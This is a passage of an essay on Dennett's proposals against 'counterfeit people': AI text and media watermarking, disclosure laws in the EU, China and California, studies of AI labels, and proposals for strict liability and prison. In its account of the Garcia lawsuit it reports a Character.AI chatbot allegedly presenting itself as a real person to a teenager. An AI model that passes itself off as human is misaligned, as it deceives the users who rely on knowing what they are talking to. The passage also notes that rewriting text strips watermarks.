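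Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method replaces the random number that would have decided between similarly likely words with one calculated from the key and the preceding words, instead of favouring a green half. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but anyone who knows which digits the players used can recognise the game afterwards. Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings.

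This method has much the same weaknesses as the green-list method. After "2 + 2 =" the model has no choice of next word, so it can't add a mark there, and factual passages and code carry a weaker watermark than ordinary prose. The watermark probably remains detectable after light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it, so it falls short of being "almost indelible", as Dennett puts it.

Honest writing can also carry a watermark. If a grandmother writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the translated letter is watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives proofreading as another possible trigger, although Anthropic says a few corrected commas are unlikely to register. A detector that labeled the grandmother's letter "fake" would be wrong in the sense Dennett cared about, because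 a real person is writing to the reader.

An ordinary phone cannot currently check for the mark. Each company has its own key, so a detector for Claude cannot identify text from other models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes text detection as in private preview in late 2026, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. This leaves out most of the people Dennett wanted to warn, those who receive the messages. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) permits the restriction while text detection remains unreliable.

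Images and sound are better suited to marking. Under the code, they should carry both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content. A screenshot discards the note, but the watermark is supposed to survive. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID watermarks for images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026), and United Nations University reports that Google also uses SynthID for audio and video. For a cloned voice on the telephone, only the watermark could help, because the listener never receives a file with metadata. The watermark would have to survive the call's compression, and the phone would need the right detector.

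The largest gap is models whose weights anyone can download. The text methods above add the mark as each word is chosen, using software outside the model, so anyone running a downloaded copy can skip that step. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the EU code suggested training the mark into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Chenchen Gu and colleagues, showed that a model can learn to produce watermarked text by itself, but that it stops doing so after further training on ordinary text. The final code encourages developers to watermark at the model level. It also calls on signatories to forbid users from stripping metadata marks, but for open-source models a note in the documentation is enough. Dennett wanted criminal penalties for removing watermarks, but even those would do little about users who never turned the watermark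 on.

### What the law requires

Harari's demand that AIs be required to identify themselves as AIs is now law in the European Union. *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) sets out the duties that took effect on 2 August 2026 under Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers, who supply AI systems, must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with one, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers, who use the systems, must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

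In Europe, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine by the first interaction at the latest. If Tavus offers its avatar Griffin there, it can't leave callers to guess for a minute, as it did in its test.

Lawmakers postponed only a small part of this. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to comply at once. The longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to the separate rules for high-risk systems. The December 2026 deadline has passed, so all the Article 50 duties now apply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

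The code of practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show that their own methods are adequate. The code encourages signatories to work with platforms on building in detection, but it doesn't oblige phone or television makers to do anything.

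China comes closer to Dennett's idea of automatic warnings. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can see or hear and labels in metadata. For sound, the accompanying standard allows a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and warn users when they find it or otherwise suspect that AI made the content. The measures set no fine of their own, and regulators punish violations under existing laws, with penalties ranging from warnings and correction orders to fines and suspension of the service.

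California banned some counterfeit people years before Dennett's essay. Since July 2019, its bot law has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Prosecutors enforce it mainly through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires a clear notice that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

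The state's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in what their systems generate, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. In 2025 lawmakers moved the act's start to 2 August 2026. They also required makers of cameras and phones, from 2028, to let users attach a mark of origin to genuine recordings, which is much closer to how a central bank marks genuine money.

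These duties will not deter a scammer who runs a downloaded model under a false name, since he is already breaking more serious laws. But they affect companies with revenue to lose, which supply most of the AI that people encounter.

### Whether a label changes what people believe

Dennett assumed that AI output would lose its influence over people who were warned about it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect,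 although more than nine in ten of the people who saw one believed it.

A field experiment on sales calls found nearly the opposite. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues had a voice chatbot telephone customers of a financial company, in a trial with more than 6,200 people. The chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff when it didn't reveal what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

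The two results may be compatible. The reasons in a written argument about student athletes are equally good or bad whoever wrote them, whereas a sales call depends on rapport with the caller, which a counterfeit person exploits. If this explains the difference, disclosure should work best against the befriending and impersonation that Dennett feared, and do little against open political persuasion. But people expected less of chatbots in 2019, and customers today might be less likely to hang up.

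Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline false lowered belief about three times as much. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article, and a reader might make the same mistake about the grandmother's translated letter.

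Labelling some material can make unlabelled material more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines and found that people then considered the false headlines without warnings more accurate. AI labels may work differently from warnings about falsehood. But if the effect carries over, marking the output of law-abiding companies would make an unmarked chatbot on a dating site more convincing.

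## The proposals for company liability and prison sentences

Watermarks work only if companies add them and swindlers leave them in, so Dennett also wanted punishments. In the Atlantic essay he asked for "extremely severe" penalties for creating counterfeit people and for passing them along. He also wanted severe penalties for people who disabled watermarks or spread AI output with the watermarks removed.

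Dennett also wanted AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, to be liable for any misuse of their products and even of the "products of their products", since he believed the systems could evolve on their own. If somebody used a company's model to build a new chatbot, and that chatbot defrauded someone, the company would owe the victim money. Dennett opposed capital punishment for any crime, but he wrote that it would be reassuring to know that senior executives and their technicians risked life in prison, on top of paying billions in restitution. He hoped insurers would do much of the daily enforcement, because insurers who might have to pay for a company's counterfeit people would insist on chatbots that are easy to recognise.

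### What the offence would be

Dennett's hope for the insurers is hard to reconcile with his ban. He expected companies that make their chatbots easy to recognise to stay in business and share in the rewards of AI, though they would still be building machines that talk like people. So he can't have meant to outlaw every system capable of passing for human. Yet he defined counterfeit people by that capability, as those "who can pass for real".

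Who would go to prison depends on whether the crime is making a machine that can pass as human or presenting a machine as human. GPT-4.5 succeeded in Jones and Bergen's Turing test after the experimenters told it to play a humanlike character. Under the first definition, OpenAI committed the crime by training the model. Under the second, the experimenters are the better suspects. On the broadest reading, even DigiDan, which Dennett helped to test, was a counterfeit Dennett.

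In 2023 the philosopher Crispin Sartwell asked on Twitter whether his cat, his Roomba or Siri was a counterfeit person, and joked that the novelist Martin Amis had been relieved to die before anyone could prosecute him for creating counterfeit people. Sartwell recounts in Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024) that he was trying to goad Dennett into defining the term before anyone criminalised anything. Dennett emailed to complain of misrepresentation, but by Sartwell's account never explained what was wrong. In a second email Dennett wrote, "I always try hard to make myself understood; sometimes I fail," and he speculated more than once that Sartwell was a chatbot.

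Sartwell overstates the vagueness. Nobody mistakes a Roomba for a human being, and readers of a novel know that its characters are invented. But he is right that Dennett proposed life sentences without saying exactly what conduct they would punish. Dennett's later remarks didn't settle the question. In a BBC interview published in April 2024, the month he died, he warned against turning a technology for knowledge into a weapon for disinformation. Spreading disinformation would be a different offence from counterfeiting people, because even a clearly labelled chatbot can do it.

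### Forged money and intent

American counterfeiting law mostly avoids this difficulty by requiring proof of intent. Under sections 471 and 472 of the federal criminal code, printed in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, making false money and passing it each carry up to 20 years in prison, but only for someone who acts "with intent to defraud". A shopkeeper who unknowingly passes on a forged $20 note commits neither crime. Dennett wanted strict liability so that nobody would have to prove "either negligence or evil intent".

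Currency law offers Dennett one precedent. The last clause of section 474(a) punishes anyone who prints or photographs a likeness of US government money without official permission, and it doesn't mention intent. Treasury rules exempt colour pictures that are one-sided and much smaller or larger than the real note, so nobody could spend them.

A law against counterfeit people could copy this design. Companies could build machines that talk like people, but releasing one without a disclosure that kept it from passing for human would be an offence. A prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the company wanted to deceive anyone, since a company knows whether it added the disclosure. This version fits most of what Dennett asked for and is close to the existing disclosure duties in the EU and California, but with prison instead of fines.

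The prison sentences are harder to defend. Dennett brought up strict liability immediately after life imprisonment and didn't make clear whether he meant it for criminal trials or only for lawsuits. If he meant both, a technician could be imprisoned for life for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. American courts have convicted executives without proof of intent, but the penalties have been small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse.

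Even deliberate counterfeiters get far less than life in prison. In *Unsettled Law*, a survey of open legal questions about generative AI, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) cite federal figures from 2014 showing that over three-quarters of counterfeiters went to prison, for an average of 16 months. But they also show why dropping the intent requirement, as Dennett did, could help. Developers don't know in advance what a model will produce for a particular user, so an offence that requires intent may leave them practically immune while their customers go to jail. Criminal negligence would hardly help, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was foreseeable.

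### What strict liability would change

Civil liability is the more practical half of Dennett's scheme. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that swindlers use to court lonely people, and the company can expect the victims to lose $10 million. Safeguards costing $2 million would cut the expected losses to $3 million. They are clearly worth having, since they would prevent $7 million of harm.

A company that skips the safeguards is already negligent under ordinary law if they cost less than the expected harm they would prevent, a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. But victims have to prove negligence, which Atkinson and Morrison expect to be exceedingly difficult because AI companies treat their testing and filtering as trade secrets and nobody knows what is customary in so new a field. If victims succeed one time in ten, a company that skips the safeguards pays $1 million on average,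 which is less than the safeguards cost.

| Rule | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, proved one time in ten | $1m | $2m | Skip them |
| Strict liability, all harm traced | $10m | $2m + $3m = $5m | Install them |
| Strict liability, a tenth of harm traced | $1m | $2m + $0.3m = $2.3m | Skip them |

Strict liability changes the company's choice in the second row because victims no longer need to show what went on inside the company. They still have to show that its chatbot caused their loss, but a widow may never learn whose model wrote the messages, or even that a model wrote them.

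In this example, strict liability makes the safeguards worthwhile for the company only if victims can trace more than two-sevenths of the harm (about 29%) to it. Negligence would need a success rate of only 20%, because a careful company then owes no damages for the harm that remains. Dennett's rule is therefore better only if it makes the company liable for considerably more of the harm than negligence would. It probably would where the chatbot's source is obvious and the company's carelessness is hard to prove, but it would do much less against anonymous fraud.

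Courts could make up for victims who don't come to court by multiplying the damages of those who do. With a tenfold multiplier, the last row of the table gives the same costs as the second, and the billions in restitution that Dennett proposed might have a similar effect. But the harm he feared most was a general loss of trust. If a thousand people become warier of strangers after hearing about romance fraud, it is unclear which of them could sue, or for how much.

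Discussing Dennett's essay, Atkinson and Morrison describe counterfeit people as slowing society's progress "even if there is no single, concrete harm", and ask whether tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, should allow claims on that basis or whether the connection is too remote. They leave the answer open. Courts would probably refuse such claims. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media and children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, and a school district is a much more definite plaintiff than a public that has lost some of its trust.

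Public authorities can act where individuals can't, because a regulator can fine a company for hiding that its chatbot is a machine without tracing anybody's loss. State attorneys general can also sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Fines for failing to disclose look more useful for addressing the loss of trust itself than the private lawsuits Dennett had in mind.

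### Chatbots as products

Schliesser points out that strict liability is already quite common in product law around the world. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The swindled widow therefore couldn't use the directive to recover her savings, although it does cover medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants must also prove that the product was defective, or persuade a court to presume it, so the directive is much narrower than the liability for any misuse that Dennett proposes. A chatbot that hid that it was an AI, in breach of the EU's disclosure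 duty, might count as defective, but courts haven't yet considered this.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as the charger's manufacturer would be. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. One difficulty is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell a system, which the Italian socialist Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Dennett's phrase "products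 of their products" would make the first company in the chain fully responsible, even if a later one had removed the safeguards.

American courts are deciding the question case by case. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging among other things that its chatbot had misrepresented itself as a real person. The company argued that strict product liability does not cover software because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument and let the defective design claim proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places the ruling in a wider trend of courts looking at how software functions and is designed.

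The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports that Garcia's claims also went forward against Character.AI's two co-founders personally. This was somewhat like Dennett's proposal to threaten executives with prison, though the co-founders risked only money. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has since settled, so the ruling shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that it would win at trial.

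OpenAI faces similar claims in larger numbers. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against it in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Another complaint, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), pleads strict liability and names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. That argument has some support, because courts have typically treated software as a service. These cases will show how well Dennett's remedy works, but mostly for harms other than impersonation, since ChatGPT's users know it is a machine.

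The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over defective design. A bipartisan group of senators went further in autumn 2026 and called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted the liability to cover the models' makers as well as their users. Their proposal is close to Dennett's, although the senators were thinking largely of cyberattacks.

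Insurers have only partly done what he hoped. Some now sell cover for chatbot errors and assess a model before they insure it, as the Canadian company Armilla has done through Lloyd's of London since 2025. Others have moved to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A large company without cover still has reason to be careful because it could lose billions of its own money, but a small one may take the risk because it can go bankrupt before it pays most of what it owes.

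### Making impersonation a crime

No jurisdiction appears to have made it a crime simply to pass an AI off as human. The closest laws protect particular people from imitation or punish deception for particular purposes. An Italian law in force since October 2025 sets a prison sentence of one to five years for harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images or recordings of them without their consent. In New Hampshire, prosecutors charged the political consultant Steve Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate over calls to voters that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. A jury acquitted him of all charges in 2025.

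The first draft of SB 1493, a Tennessee bill for the 2026 session, went much further. It would have made it a felony, punishable by at least 15 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to simulate a human being. This is Dennett's offence defined by what an AI can do, and it could have applied to the makers of most popular chatbots, however clearly they labelled them as AI.

Harari's proposal was narrower. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July 2023, he called for 20 years in jail for those who fake people, or who allow fake people on their platforms "without taking effective countermeasures". *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he would not ban making the bots. A company could offer an AI doctor as long as patients knew it wasn't human. His version is better than Dennett's because it identifies the forbidden act and lets platforms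 avoid punishment by taking effective precautions.

Dennett had sent the manuscript of his essay to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who renewed the call in 2026 in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. By then software agents could telephone people and pretend to be human, and Marcus expected scammers to be among the first to use them. He wants Congress to forbid anyone to present machine output as human. He would also ban deepfakes of living people made without their express consent, with exceptions for obvious parody and similar cases, and stop chatbots from using the first person.

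The first two rules target deception, but the third would apply even when users know what they are talking to. Marcus wants a federal law partly because he thinks the federal government is undermining the states' power to regulate AI.

### Free speech, open models and surveillance

Any such law in the United States would have to comply with the First Amendment. Atkinson and Morrison explain that if a chatbot's output is its developers' speech, the law must be substantially related to at least an important government interest, and in stricter cases must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling one. If the output is nobody's speech, the government has much more freedom to regulate it. In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the plaintiff's claims, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The judge said she was not prepared,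 at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

Fraud has no constitutional protection even when it is speech, so a law against fraud by chatbots should be constitutional. A ban on ever presenting a chatbot as human is more doubtful. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, partly because it covered lies that gained the liar nothing. California's bot law is less open to this objection because it covers only deception meant to influence sales or votes.

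Models that anyone can download are a problem for strict liability. A company can build safeguards into such a model, but users can remove them, so the $2 million in the example might buy little protection. The company's surest way to limit its liability would be not to publish the model. Dennett might have welcomed that, but swindlers could still download models from developers in countries beyond the reach of the victims' courts, while universities and small firms would lose suppliers who obey the law. The EU directive instead exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

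Schliesser's fear of a surveillance society applies to liability too. He worries that a series of decisions, each meant to prevent some harm, could together lock in a worse political outcome than anyone intended. Strict liability could contribute to this even if no government set out to watch anybody. A company that must pay for every misuse of its chatbot has good reason to check its customers' identities, store their conversations and search them for signs of fraud, including conversations about an illness or a debt. Schliesser still wants governments to act, by taking expert evidence early and drafting carefully calibrated laws. A disclosure duty carries less risk of surveillance, because a company can tell users that they are talking to a machine without finding out who they are.
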